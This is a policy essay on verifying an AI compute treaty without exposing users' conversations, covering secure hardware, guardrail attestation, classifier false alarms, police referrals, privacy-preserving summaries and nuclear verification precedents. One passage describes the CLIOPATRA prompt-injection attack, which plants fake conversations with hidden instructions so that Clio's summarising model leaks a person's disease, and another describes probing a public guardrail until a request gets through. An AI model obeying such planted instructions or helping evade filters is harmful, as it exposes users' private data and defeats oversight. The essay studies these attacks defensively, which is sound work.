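The physical attacks all require someone to reach the hardware, so one remedy is to make it impossible to do so secretly. A tamper-evident enclosure shows when someone has opened it, and a stronger kind also erases the keys inside. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides would inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. This is difficult because chips in large data centres fail often and every replacement is an opportunity to install a rigged part, so inspectors would have to supervise maintenance.

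Engineers can reduce the need to trust manufacturers by publishing the design of the most important parts. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the small security component that measures software and guards the keys. Google has put OpenTitan chips in Chromebooks. An open design lets both governments look for back doors, though it doesn't prove that the factory built the chip as designed. A physically unclonable function derives the key from tiny random differences between chips. The manufacturer then doesn't have to choose a key, so it has no list of keys to hand to a government, although someone still has to certify which chips are genuine.

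Another approach is to require signatures from more than one supplier. Apple bases the attestation of its servers at Google on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. A treaty could require every server to have one American and one Chinese security chip, so that a report could be false only if both chips failed.

The way the two sides combine their hardware affects how easily data can leak. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test separately on several vendors' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it puts the model and the test questions in every enclave, and a single broken one can leak them. Users' conversations would be safer on one server guarded by two security chips than on two servers that each get a copy.

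The most ambitious proposal would build the treaty's rules into the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe "flexHEGs", which put a separate guarantee processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and can block work that breaks the rules. Both sides could audit the processor's design, and governments could update the rules without replacing the chip.

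FlexHEGs address the problem of the second virtual machine because the guarantee processor monitors the whole chip rather than one program on it. They could also protect privacy, since the processor could report only that the chip had followed the rules. However, the processor would sit close to the data in every conversation, so a flaw in it could severely compromise users' privacy. Governments might also fear that a rival could use the update mechanism to switch off their chips.

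Harack and colleagues estimate that chips with any new built-in mechanism would need several years to become a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. They think separate devices such as network taps could take as little as several months of focused work. They also think today's enclaves and new network hardware may be usable in parallel, so that a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems.

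### Who would pay for it

Gloria Z argues that companies will build much of this equipment even without a treaty, because customers want private AI. A user's phone already runs nearly the same check that an inspector would. Governments could then add treaty requirements to systems that companies had built for profit, instead of forcing them to install equipment that only costs them money.

Apple, Google and Meta have built AI services on secure hardware that attests to the software it runs, and Sun and Guzzo's *Private AI* (2026) presented TikTok's version at a privacy conference in June. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that advances from Google's work with Apple will benefit all of Google's cloud customers. Demand for these services is also affecting the chips. In November 2026, Google introduced its first AI chip for confidential computing. It paired the chip with AMD processors instead of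 its own, probably because its audited security software works only on AMD's and Intel's type of processor (TechRadar, *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*). Regular outside audits have also become part of the product. Apple has published four independent reports on its service, for periods ending between July 2025 and April 2026.

But customers pay for privacy, while a treaty also requires an account of all of a company's machines. Someone who asks a model about two medicines cares whether anyone can read the question, not whether the company's other chips are training a forbidden model, so no company earns more by proving what those chips are doing. Gloria Z also concedes that companies gain little from resisting the most extreme attackers, and expects the first weaknesses to come from complacency, such as uninstalled updates and skipped checks. The manufacturers' response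 to the physical attacks of 2025 suggests how much security the market will provide on its own.

Companies will probably pay for GPUs with enclaves, public software logs and reproducible builds to meet commercial demand. These are expensive, and they are also useful to an inspector. Governments would have to pay for the enclosures, jointly controlled keys and full accounting of chips. They would also have to start early, because companies are choosing their hardware now and have no reason to leave room for a second country's security chip.

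## Checking rules about content without reading conversations

Power meters, network taps and proofs of which model ran can't distinguish a question about growing tomatoes from one about growing anthrax, because both can use the same model, chip and number of tokens. If a treaty bans help with weapons, or AI systems doing AI research on their own, a person or program has to examine the text. Designers have tried to leave that job to software, so that the verifier receives only evidence that a filter ran, a statistical summary, or proof that a user was entitled to ask.

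### A filter that provably ran

The most direct design puts a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, in the same secure enclave as the model. Every prompt and answer has to pass through the classifier. The verifier checks an attestation that covers the classifier's code but never receives the text.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a version for AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks. Their paper, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, calls the filter a "guardrail".

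1. The developer loads a published program into an enclave, which measures it. The program contains the guardrail and controls everything the agent receives and sends.
2. The developer then loads the agent itself, whose instructions stay secret.
3. For each request x, the program produces a response r. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and Hash(x, r).
4. The user compares the measurement with the published code and recomputes the hash.

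To test this, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. The user's check caught every change. Running in the enclave added 34% to response times on average, and signing each report took about a tenth of a second. The enclave machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one. These figures are of little use for estimating the overhead at a large service, because the agent sent its questions to models on other companies' computers.

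A treaty would need a stricter version, because this one lets the developer read the conversation, and Hash(x, r) lacks the secret random number that a commitment needs to hide a short prompt. Inspectors also wouldn't need a report on every answer. The example service could report every hour that all 42 million answers went through the filter, and how many were refused.

Even when a guardrail runs, it can miss unsafe content. The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in a standard test set. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test different wordings on a private copy until one gets through. A state that wanted weapons help from its own model could do this for months. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

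### 100,000 innocent conversations a day

A better classifier would still run into the base-rate problem, in which false alarms outnumber real ones because the thing it looks for is so rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the example service's billion daily answers give forbidden help. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the rest:

- Innocent conversations flagged: 1 billion × 0.0001 = 100,000
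- Forbidden conversations flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- Share of flags that are correct: 900 ÷ 100,900 ≈ 0.9%

An error rate of 0.01% is also optimistic. Jin and colleagues' results imply that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 11% of the safe examples. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 110 million conversations a day. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than the test set, where nearly a quarter of the examples were unsafe, but 11% is 1,100 times as high as 0.01%.

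Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, someone who sent 20 messages a day for a year would have a 52% chance of at least one false flag if the errors fell at random. The same person had about a 2.3% chance of being drawn for a random rerun. But in practice, most people would never trigger the classifier, while a toxicologist or a crime novelist might do so every week.

Gloria Z suggests passing flagged text to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do with it. If that system cleared 99% of the innocent conversations and kept 90% of the forbidden ones, about 1,000 innocent and 810 forbidden conversations would remain. That would be a large improvement, but this estimate assumes that the two systems make different mistakes. If the first wrongly flags a question about antidotes, the second may well do the same.

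A ban on automated AI research would be even harder to enforce this way. Much of the work is ordinary programming, and a student fixing a training script may send the same request as an agent improving a secret model. Evidence of a violation would come from the pattern across thousands of requests.

### Who reads a flagged conversation

The software could refuse flagged requests and count the refusals without anyone reading the conversations. The service would then wrongly refuse 100,000 requests a day, which would annoy users but wouldn't expose what they wrote. However, a refused user can rephrase the question and try again. To catch repeated attempts, the service has to store flags and link them to an account.

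Companies already do more than refuse requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag possible violence, and trained staff then review the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or escalate the case. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban.

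If staff at the example service spent five minutes on each of the 100,000 false flags, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. Their decisions would also be difficult, as a case in Canada shows. In June 2025 OpenAI's system flagged a user, and the company banned the account after staff reviewed it but did not tell the police. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge that left eight people dead, according to DW. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that staff had found no credible and imminent planning. She added that the shooter had opened a second account, and that under looser criteria OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police.

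OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content in the whole first half of the year. The company gave no baseline for the referrals (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so outsiders can't judge how selective it is.

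Some referrals look well founded. A Florida man described to ChatGPT how he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her. According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him after comparing the chats with messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that his lawyer said he owned no guns.

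Other cases are less clear. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Anthropic's Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Anthropic reported her, and she now faces a felony charge, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). She told investigators that she used Claude like a diary. Anthropic had reported a San Francisco man in August who claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He said he was joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that the company publishes no threshold for reporting users, but doesn't argue that it should have kept quiet in either case.

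Human review can also clear the wrong person. A lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* alleges that OpenAI suspended a man's account over "mass casualty weapons" and restored it after human review. Police later charged him with four felonies. Futurism also warns that someone could type threats under a victim's name to get armed police sent to the victim's home.

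A rule against weapons help doesn't require a treaty body to do any of this. If the treaty made companies report flagged users to inspectors, a rival government would receive people's names, and nearly all of those people would be innocent. Refusals and counts would be enough to show the filter was working as agreed, and domestic law could deal with threats of violence separately.

### Summaries of large groups

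To find out whether a service is doing large amounts of AI research, a verifier can ask what its users do as a group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to show how people used Claude across millions of conversations without staff reading them.

Clio works in four stages. A small model describes each conversation in general terms and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group. Finally, another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and summaries graded 3 or higher pass.

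These protections usually work, but nobody can prove that they always will. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system. Their imagined attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 fake conversations that resemble the target's. The target's conversation brings the group up to 50, so Clio summarises the group. The fake conversations contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the disease.

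Annamalai and colleagues attacked Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic conversations they targeted. When they named a disease, they were almost never wrong. The attack succeeded less often when Clio processed more conversations. The model that graded privacy missed major leaks.

Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. In August 2026 it opened the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers, and reported that third-party auditors had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover an attacker who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries. Under a treaty, that attacker could be the inspecting state, which could pay for millions of fake conversations. The inspected state could use the same trick to make the summarising model describe weapons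 research as something harmless.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model following its instructions. It limits how much one record can affect what gets published. Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E:

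Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. When ε is 0.1, including your conversation makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. When ε is 1, the factor is 2.7, and when ε is 10, it is about 22,000. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that your conversation is in the data. Ignoring δ, the published result can raise that to at most 73% if ε is 1 and 99.995% if ε is 10.

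For a simple count, the software can achieve this by adding a random number. If the filter refused 5,312 requests in an hour and ε is 1, the published count might be 5,311 or 5,314. It would be within five of the true count more than 99% of the time, so an inspector would lose almost no accuracy.

Written summaries lose much more. At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a differentially private alternative to Clio. It adds noise to how conversations are grouped and to the size of each group, then drops the small groups. A model picks up to five words from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the software adds noise to the word counts. Another model writes the summary from the most common words, without seeing any conversation. Fake conversations can't defeat the privacy guarantee, because it holds whatever else is in the data.

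Liu and colleagues tested how many of the topics found by a non-private version survived under different privacy settings. The score fell from 0.723 with the weakest setting to 0.078 with the strongest, as the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting was fairly loose, since its separate ε values add up to about 5. In the worst case, that would allow an observer to go from 50% to 99.3% certainty, though actual leaks may be far smaller.

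The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than to each person. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the bound on ε is 100 times as large, and a bound that large guarantees practically nothing. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history to future work.

Differential privacy can't help a verifier find a single forbidden conversation, because it is designed to hide whether any one conversation is present. Group summaries therefore work much better for checking a limit on automated AI research, which takes a lot of computing, than for checking a ban on helping someone make a nerve agent. The summarising software would also have to run in an enclave, or the company could invent the results.

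### Credentials without names

Some rules depend on who is asking. A vaccine researcher may need an answer that the service should refuse to almost everyone else. The simplest check is to ask for identification, but that links a name to a sensitive question. Age checks have a similar problem. Constantin reports that OpenAI estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and that adults it mistakes for minors can confirm their age through an outside company.

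An anonymous credential proves that someone belongs to an approved group without showing which member they are. One way to make such a credential is with a blind signature, the method behind the single-use passes in Apple's private service. Suppose a university certifies vaccine researchers. It publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps a third number, 7, secret. Every result in the calculation is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 33.

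1. A researcher shows the university proof of her job. Her phone picks a random token, 5, and a random mask, 2. It sends the university 5 × 2³ = 40, which wraps around to 7.
2. The university signs this by raising it to its secret power. 7⁷ wraps around to 28, which it sends back.
3. The phone divides by the mask: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. This is the university's signature on the token.
4. When she needs a restricted answer, her phone sends the enclave 5 and 14. The enclave calculates 14³ = 2,744, which wraps around to 5, so the signature is valid.

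The university has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 and 14 later, even if the AI company shows it those numbers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes forging a signature infeasible. The enclave also keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can reuse one. For other properties, Gloria Z suggests a zero-knowledge proof of age, based on an identity check by a third party. The user would prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth.

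Credentials would also reduce the base-rate problem. A toxicologist whose question triggers the classifier could present a token instead of explaining herself to a reviewer. But a token hides her only among the other people who hold one. If a country has 30 certified researchers in some field, a question and its time of day may be enough to identify one of them. The company may also know who the toxicologist is from her login or payment. Another weakness is that she could sell her tokens.

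The issuer is a bigger worry under a treaty. A government that wanted to evade a ban could have one of its universities certify its own weapons scientists, and the tokens' anonymity would keep them from being identified. The two states could require a signature from an issuer on each side and agree on how many tokens each may issue. Blind signatures make the tokens easy to count, because the issuer has to sign each one separately.

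### A scanner with a new target

Civil-liberties groups could object that a system built to find weapons questions can find anything else. Critics raised the same objection to client-side scanning, in which a phone checks photos or messages before encrypting them and reports only forbidden material. In 2021 Apple proposed scanning iPhones for known images of child abuse, but later dropped the plan. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that such scanning can fail, be evaded and be abused, and rejected the claim that it is safer because it happens on the user's own device.

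A classifier in an enclave has much the same structure. It scans everything and normally reports little, but whoever controls it decides what counts as forbidden. A government could make it look for plans to protest instead of plans to make a nerve agent by replacing only the file of weights.

The comparison is inexact because most chat companies can already read users' messages on their servers, so a sealed classifier could be an improvement for their users. The objection is strongest for services that promise nobody can read conversations, because there the scanner creates a new ability to inspect them.

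Rules about content also tend to grow even when nobody secretly plans it. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". This change may be sensible, but it also restricts historians, and OpenAI only had to announce it.

### A government that can order the change

Supporters of enclaves can reply that nobody could change the scanner secretly. With published code and a public log like Apple's, a new classifier would appear in the log as a new measurement, and researchers could compare each version with the last. The public could check less under phone scanning plans, because a list of forbidden images has to stay secret.

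This reply works well against a rogue employee or a company acting alone, but less well against a government with legal power over the company. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. The public learned of the order through the press. A log might have exposed a change to the software, but Apple would still have been bound by the order.

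A government could also avoid making a revealing change:

- It could have the classifier retrained. The log would show a new hash, but companies would update classifiers regularly to catch new tricks, and nobody can tell from millions of weights what a classifier has learned to detect.
- It could leave the classifier alone and demand whatever the system that handles flagged conversations has kept.
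- It could order an update to the app on the user's phone, so that the app accepts software that isn't in the log.
- It could obtain a chip maker's signing key and forge the attestations.

Publishing the classifier would help researchers test it for unexpected targets, for example by feeding it political messages. It would also give weapons makers the private copy they need to practice evading it. The two states could share the weights only with inspectors and independent testers, but the public would then have to trust those people.

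A treaty adds one protection that an ordinary service lacks. If both governments have to approve every version of the scanner, neither can change it without the other noticing. But the foreign government has no duty to the users, and it might let the scanner search for more content in exchange for approval to expand its own.

The safest arrangement is probably to limit what the scanner can do with a match. If the enclave can only refuse to answer and add to a noisy hourly count, a government that changed what the scanner looks for could censor a topic but could not learn who had asked about it. To get names, it would have to change the code to let text or account details leave the enclave. An outside reviewer would have a good chance of spotting that change because, unlike a retrained classifier, it would appear in readable code.

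## How treaty rules and inspection bodies set the cost to privacy

Limits on what a scanner can do with a match help users only after governments have agreed to scan. Governments can protect users earlier by choosing a rule that inspectors can enforce without any person or program interpreting conversations.

### The least each rule requires

The least intrusive rule, and also the most drastic, is to make data centres switch off their chips. This would put nobody's conversations at risk, but the public would lose a billion answers a day. Inspectors would need to know only where the chips are and whether they are drawing power. At full load, the example service's 10,000 chips use about 7 megawatts. A hidden 100 chips would add about 70 kilowatts, which is easy to miss at a busy site but much harder to miss at one that should be using almost nothing. *Recent work on AI workload verification*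 (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says a pause on training today would probably have to work this way, with inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready.

Chips can stay on under a cap on the total computation used to train a model, but inspectors need to know which chips were training, for how long, and whether one run continued another. Otherwise a company could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations with eleven runs of 10²³, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Commitments to the weights at the start and end of every run would show whether runs were connected without revealing the weights. For chips that serve the public, inspectors need only evidence that the chips weren't training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing, and its division between training and inference,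 among the things states can verify now or soon. Kimpson distinguished training from inference using only measurements of electric current, although on a single chip.

If the treaty allows inference only on listed models, inspectors also need to know whether each sampled answer came from one. A machine has to process the sampled conversations to check this, but it doesn't have to interpret them.

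Enforcing a treaty limit on what AI is used for requires interpreting conversations. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an "Auditor" computer that searches sampled conversations for content such as bomb-making instructions and outputs only a signed message that the conversation complied with the treaty. The inspector may therefore learn no more than it would under a treaty based on a list of models.

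| Rule | Least the inspector must learn | What has to process users' text |
|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off | Where the chips are and whether they draw power | Nothing |
| Cap on training computation | Which chips trained, for how long, and which runs belong together | Nothing, if power readings and slow links are precise enough |
| Listed models only | Whether sampled answers came from a listed model | A rerun or a proof |
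| Limits on purpose | Whether anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose | Software that interprets the text |

These minimums cover declared work. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching chips off also requires a verified account of how companies use their computing. That includes rules without any reference to computing, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally, because the company could break them on unmonitored chips.

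A milder rule may not reduce the inspection needed. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement that would let the United States and China keep training large models if they declared each large run in advance and allowed monitoring. To find an undeclared run, inspectors would still need chip inventories, tamper-evident records and access to suspicious sites.

The choice of equipment affects how easily governments can tighten the rule later. Cankaya sees it as an advantage that evidence from his network taps could be used to check for training, unlisted models and forbidden uses. This versatility is a risk for users, because an inspectorate that installed the taps to enforce a training cap could begin checking what people ask about by changing the software that analyses the samples. Slow links between chips don't create an archive of conversations, so governments that relied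 on them would have to install new equipment before they could do the same, which would take time and be hard to do quietly.

### Stopping training but not inference

Governments could pause training but let existing models keep answering questions, as a compromise between switching chips off and monitoring every kind of work. The best-known version is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure, and all new training runs would stop. Both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres that the other's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the monitoring technology in the plan's verification supplement would take one or two years to prepare.

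A ban on all training is simple to inspect because an inspector doesn't have to judge whether a particular run is too large or uses the wrong data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists measures that include wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a partly trained model disappears before anyone can copy it out, and rerunning answers to leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden messages. Any one of the measures would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Developers might need a year or more to find a way around them, and governments could use that time to build something better.

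Most of these measures are good for users. Memory wipes even delete the text of recent conversations from the chips. But wipes would be awkward to combine with slow links, because reloading a large model over such a link takes months. Each group of chips would therefore need its own read-only copy of the permitted weights. Rerunning answers is the only measure that involves conversations, and its target is ambitious. The scheme by Rinberg and colleagues left up to 0.5% of the capacity, about 50 times the target.

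The plan also suggests a limit on how closely inspectors need to look. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If 1.5% of the world's chips are missing, there is little point in reading transcripts to account for the last 0.01% of chip time at declared sites. This comparison holds only if a cheater can use the missing chips, and a thousand chips in one hidden building are much more useful for training than a thousand scattered among hundreds of owners.

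Lui sees some use in inference-only verification but cautions against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. She doesn't argue for going straight to training verification, in which inspectors check that training stays within agreed limits. Training verification would be technically harder but would let some training continue. The AI Futures Project also wants verified training eventually, so they disagree largely about how much of the work on it can wait.

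There are good reasons to keep a pause on training short. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that secret projects become more likely the longer a pause lasts. A pause would also prevent companies from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault, or updating the classifier that screens its answers, unless the treaty made exceptions. Inspectors would need some way to check those exceptions.

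How well inference checks work also depends on who is trying to evade them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. These ratings are expert judgments rather than results of attacks on working equipment, although a second rater agreed fairly well on a sample of them. They are evidence against relying on inference checks alone, but weaker evidence against combining those checks with restrictions on hardware.

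How much each kind of verification exposes users depends on where the inspectors work. Inference-only verification concentrates inspectors at the sites that hold live conversations. Training verification also covers the companies' training data, which includes some old conversations. A pause enforced mainly with slow links and memory wipes would therefore expose users least, but one enforced by opening a large share of conversations could expose them more than a well-designed training cap would.

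### How much secrecy a treaty can afford

Some people in the field would rather remove the secrecy than build technology to work around it. They argue that cheaters can exploit any category of data that inspectors may not see. For example, a company could disguise research as private customer traffic. One such proposal, Plan A, would make all AI research public. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the principle as letting everyone see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Everyone could also run any experiment that a researcher could. If one side disliked what it found, the two sides could discuss banning it.

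*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic technology. People can do this work now, and an experienced auditor may notice something that sensor designers didn't anticipate.

The opposing view is that no state or company would sign such an agreement. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They propose that inspectors analyse models, data and code confidentially. Harack and colleagues also see security concerns as an obstacle to agreement, but think early research could reduce them. Companies that build verification tools have a commercial interest in this position. Amodo calls its version "structured transparency", in which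 the parties agree on a few claims that outsiders may check and withhold everything else, including weights and customer data.

An article in Lawfare points out that a human inspector remembers what she sees, whereas both sides can examine a program and confirm that it keeps nothing it doesn't need. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated this kind of mutual inspection with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The program's advantage depends on the computer being as trustworthy as the program, which attacks on secure enclaves put in doubt. Even so, the difference matters especially for conversations, because a person who has read a stranger's medical questions can't delete them from memory.

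Total research transparency mainly concerns research, but companies also study and train on users' conversations. If everyone could see whatever researchers see, the treaty would need an explicit exception for those conversations. Comprehensive access for auditors could be worse for privacy, because a thorough auditor would also ask for a company's logs and transcripts.

Confidentiality helps users more, but partly as a side effect of protecting business secrets. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the verifier receives only hashes because the evidence contains both business secrets and customer data. A company will try hard to keep its weights from rivals. It has less reason to protect a table that shows when each customer was awake, and its negotiators might offer that table in exchange for keeping the training code secret.

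Many users also have no government representing them in the negotiations. If the example service is American and a third of its customers live in Brazil or Indonesia, neither the American nor the Chinese government is accountable to those customers. Their own governments could bargain for access to the service, but most have little to offer in return.

The two positions conflict less if the treaty handles research and conversations separately. A state could open its training code and model designs to inspectors without showing them users' conversations. Openness about code would also help users, because outsiders could examine every program that handles their messages. Companies would resist because the arrangement would expose their trade secrets.

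### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument about how much access was enough when they discussed a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides had other disagreements, but the gap between these numbers came to represent them.

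No scientist had calculated either number, three inspections or seven. If one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year was a secret test, inspectors who chose at random would have a 3% chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. In practice they would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better, but choosing between three and seven still meant judging how much uncertainty each government could accept and how much spying it would risk.

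The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because the negotiators never agreed on the intrusive inspections needed to verify a ban on them. Governments might do the same with AI by banning large training runs, which inspectors can look for without reading text, and leaving out rules about content. That would protect users' privacy but permit much of the misuse that worries governments.

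An advantage of bargaining over samples of AI answers, compared with test sites, is that negotiators can give up a good deal of access and still catch a large, continuous violation. If 0.1% of records are false, cutting daily challenges from 3,200 to 1,400 would lower the chance of catching at least one false record from 96% to 75% a day, but the chance over a week would still be about 99.99%.

Daley expects pressure in the other direction. Each extra measure can reveal something valuable, but limits on access leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more access. AI makes this worse because better analysis helps inspectors both find violations and infer secrets from the same data.

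### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Arms-control researchers have studied a problem that looks even closer to this one. To verify that a country is dismantling real warheads, an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds one. Measuring its radiation would help but could reveal the warhead's design.

An information barrier takes the measurement and hides it. A small computer compares the detector's reading with agreed criteria, such as whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and switches on a green or red light. The United States and Russia worked on such devices with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. The host has to be sure that the device won't leak the reading, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the green light. The sealed computing cluster for AI has the same two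 problems.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, found a way to avoid recording the secret at all. In simplified form, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The two sides agree on a genuine warhead to use as a template, perhaps one that the inspector picks at random from a deployed missile.
2. The host prepares two identical sets of detectors, which form countable bubbles when neutrons hit them. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector, the host loads it with 700 bubbles in advance. If another would receive 650, the host loads it with 350.
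3. The inspector decides which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the object under test.
4. The two sides send a beam of neutrons through both objects. If both are genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, so the inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through instead of 300, that detector shows about 1,200.

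A host could load one set of detectors with starting numbers that suit a fake warhead, but half the time the inspector would put that set behind the genuine warhead and see the mismatch. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the inspector would have a 97% chance of catching the host. Detector counts vary randomly, by about 32 either way when the average is 1,000. The host varies the starting numbers in a matching way so that this variation doesn't reveal anything either.

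The 2014 paper relied on simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the protocol in 2016 by comparing arrangements of metal cubes, but no inspectors have used it on warheads under a treaty.

The comparison with AI works fairly well for a model's weights. They are one fixed object, the owner wants to hide them, and an inspector can compare them with an approved template through a commitment. The comparison works badly for conversations because each one is different, so there is no template, and a host can't load a detector to cancel out a message that nobody has written yet.

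The more important difference is that warheads contain no third party's private data. The state that owns a warhead also owns its secrets, so it can decide how much to reveal and always has a strong reason to check that the information barrier works during an inspection. Under a compute treaty, a company and two governments would hold users' secrets, and none of them would suffer much from a leak. The treaty would therefore have to make somebody responsible for checking the barrier that protects users' conversations.

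### People who could speak for users

Banking offers a better precedent for users. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained records of international transfers from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2006. A 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States allowed searches only to counter terrorism, banned data mining and required the Treasury to delete unused data after five years. Europol, the EU's police agency, must approve each request for data, and an EU-appointed overseer in Washington can block individual searches.

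This is a working international agreement about the private data of people who never signed it, and it shows how a limit on use can fail. In 2011 the body that supervised Europol's data protection reported that the American requests were too abstract for Europol to check properly, but Europol approved them anyway. An overseer for AI inspections would need to see which record an inspector wanted, and why, before anyone opened it.

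Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s. Daley suggests a jointly governed secretariat for AI, with "managed access", which lets the host cover or remove unrelated secrets before a visit. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes verifiers from countries such as Australia that have no leading AI companies, since they would have no laboratory of their own to favour and less use for a rival's methods. It concedes that Beijing wouldn't regard an American ally as neutral. Using inspectors from both sides makes a false verdict less likely, but it can also double the number of foreign governments with access to a user's messages. This matters much less if the inspectors work only with verdicts and totals.

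Governments could keep most inspectors away from users by separating civilian inference from everything else. Chips that serve the public would sit behind slow links, and chips that can train large models would be at other sites with closer inspection. India did something similar with nuclear power when it agreed to put 14 of 22 reactors under international inspection and keep the other eight outside, but an AI treaty couldn't leave the training sites uninspected. Separation would waste chips, because companies could no longer do research on the machines that serve customers when demand is low. If the example service were only 60% busy on average, the equivalent of 4,000 chips would stand idle.

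Evidence from employees could reduce the need for data about users. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff among their six layers of verification. If 50 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. But a loyal team of five would probably keep the secret, and a state can threaten people's families. Another layer is national intelligence, which governments already use to check on each other. However, an agency that intercepts a rival's communications may collect users' messages without any of the treaty's limits.

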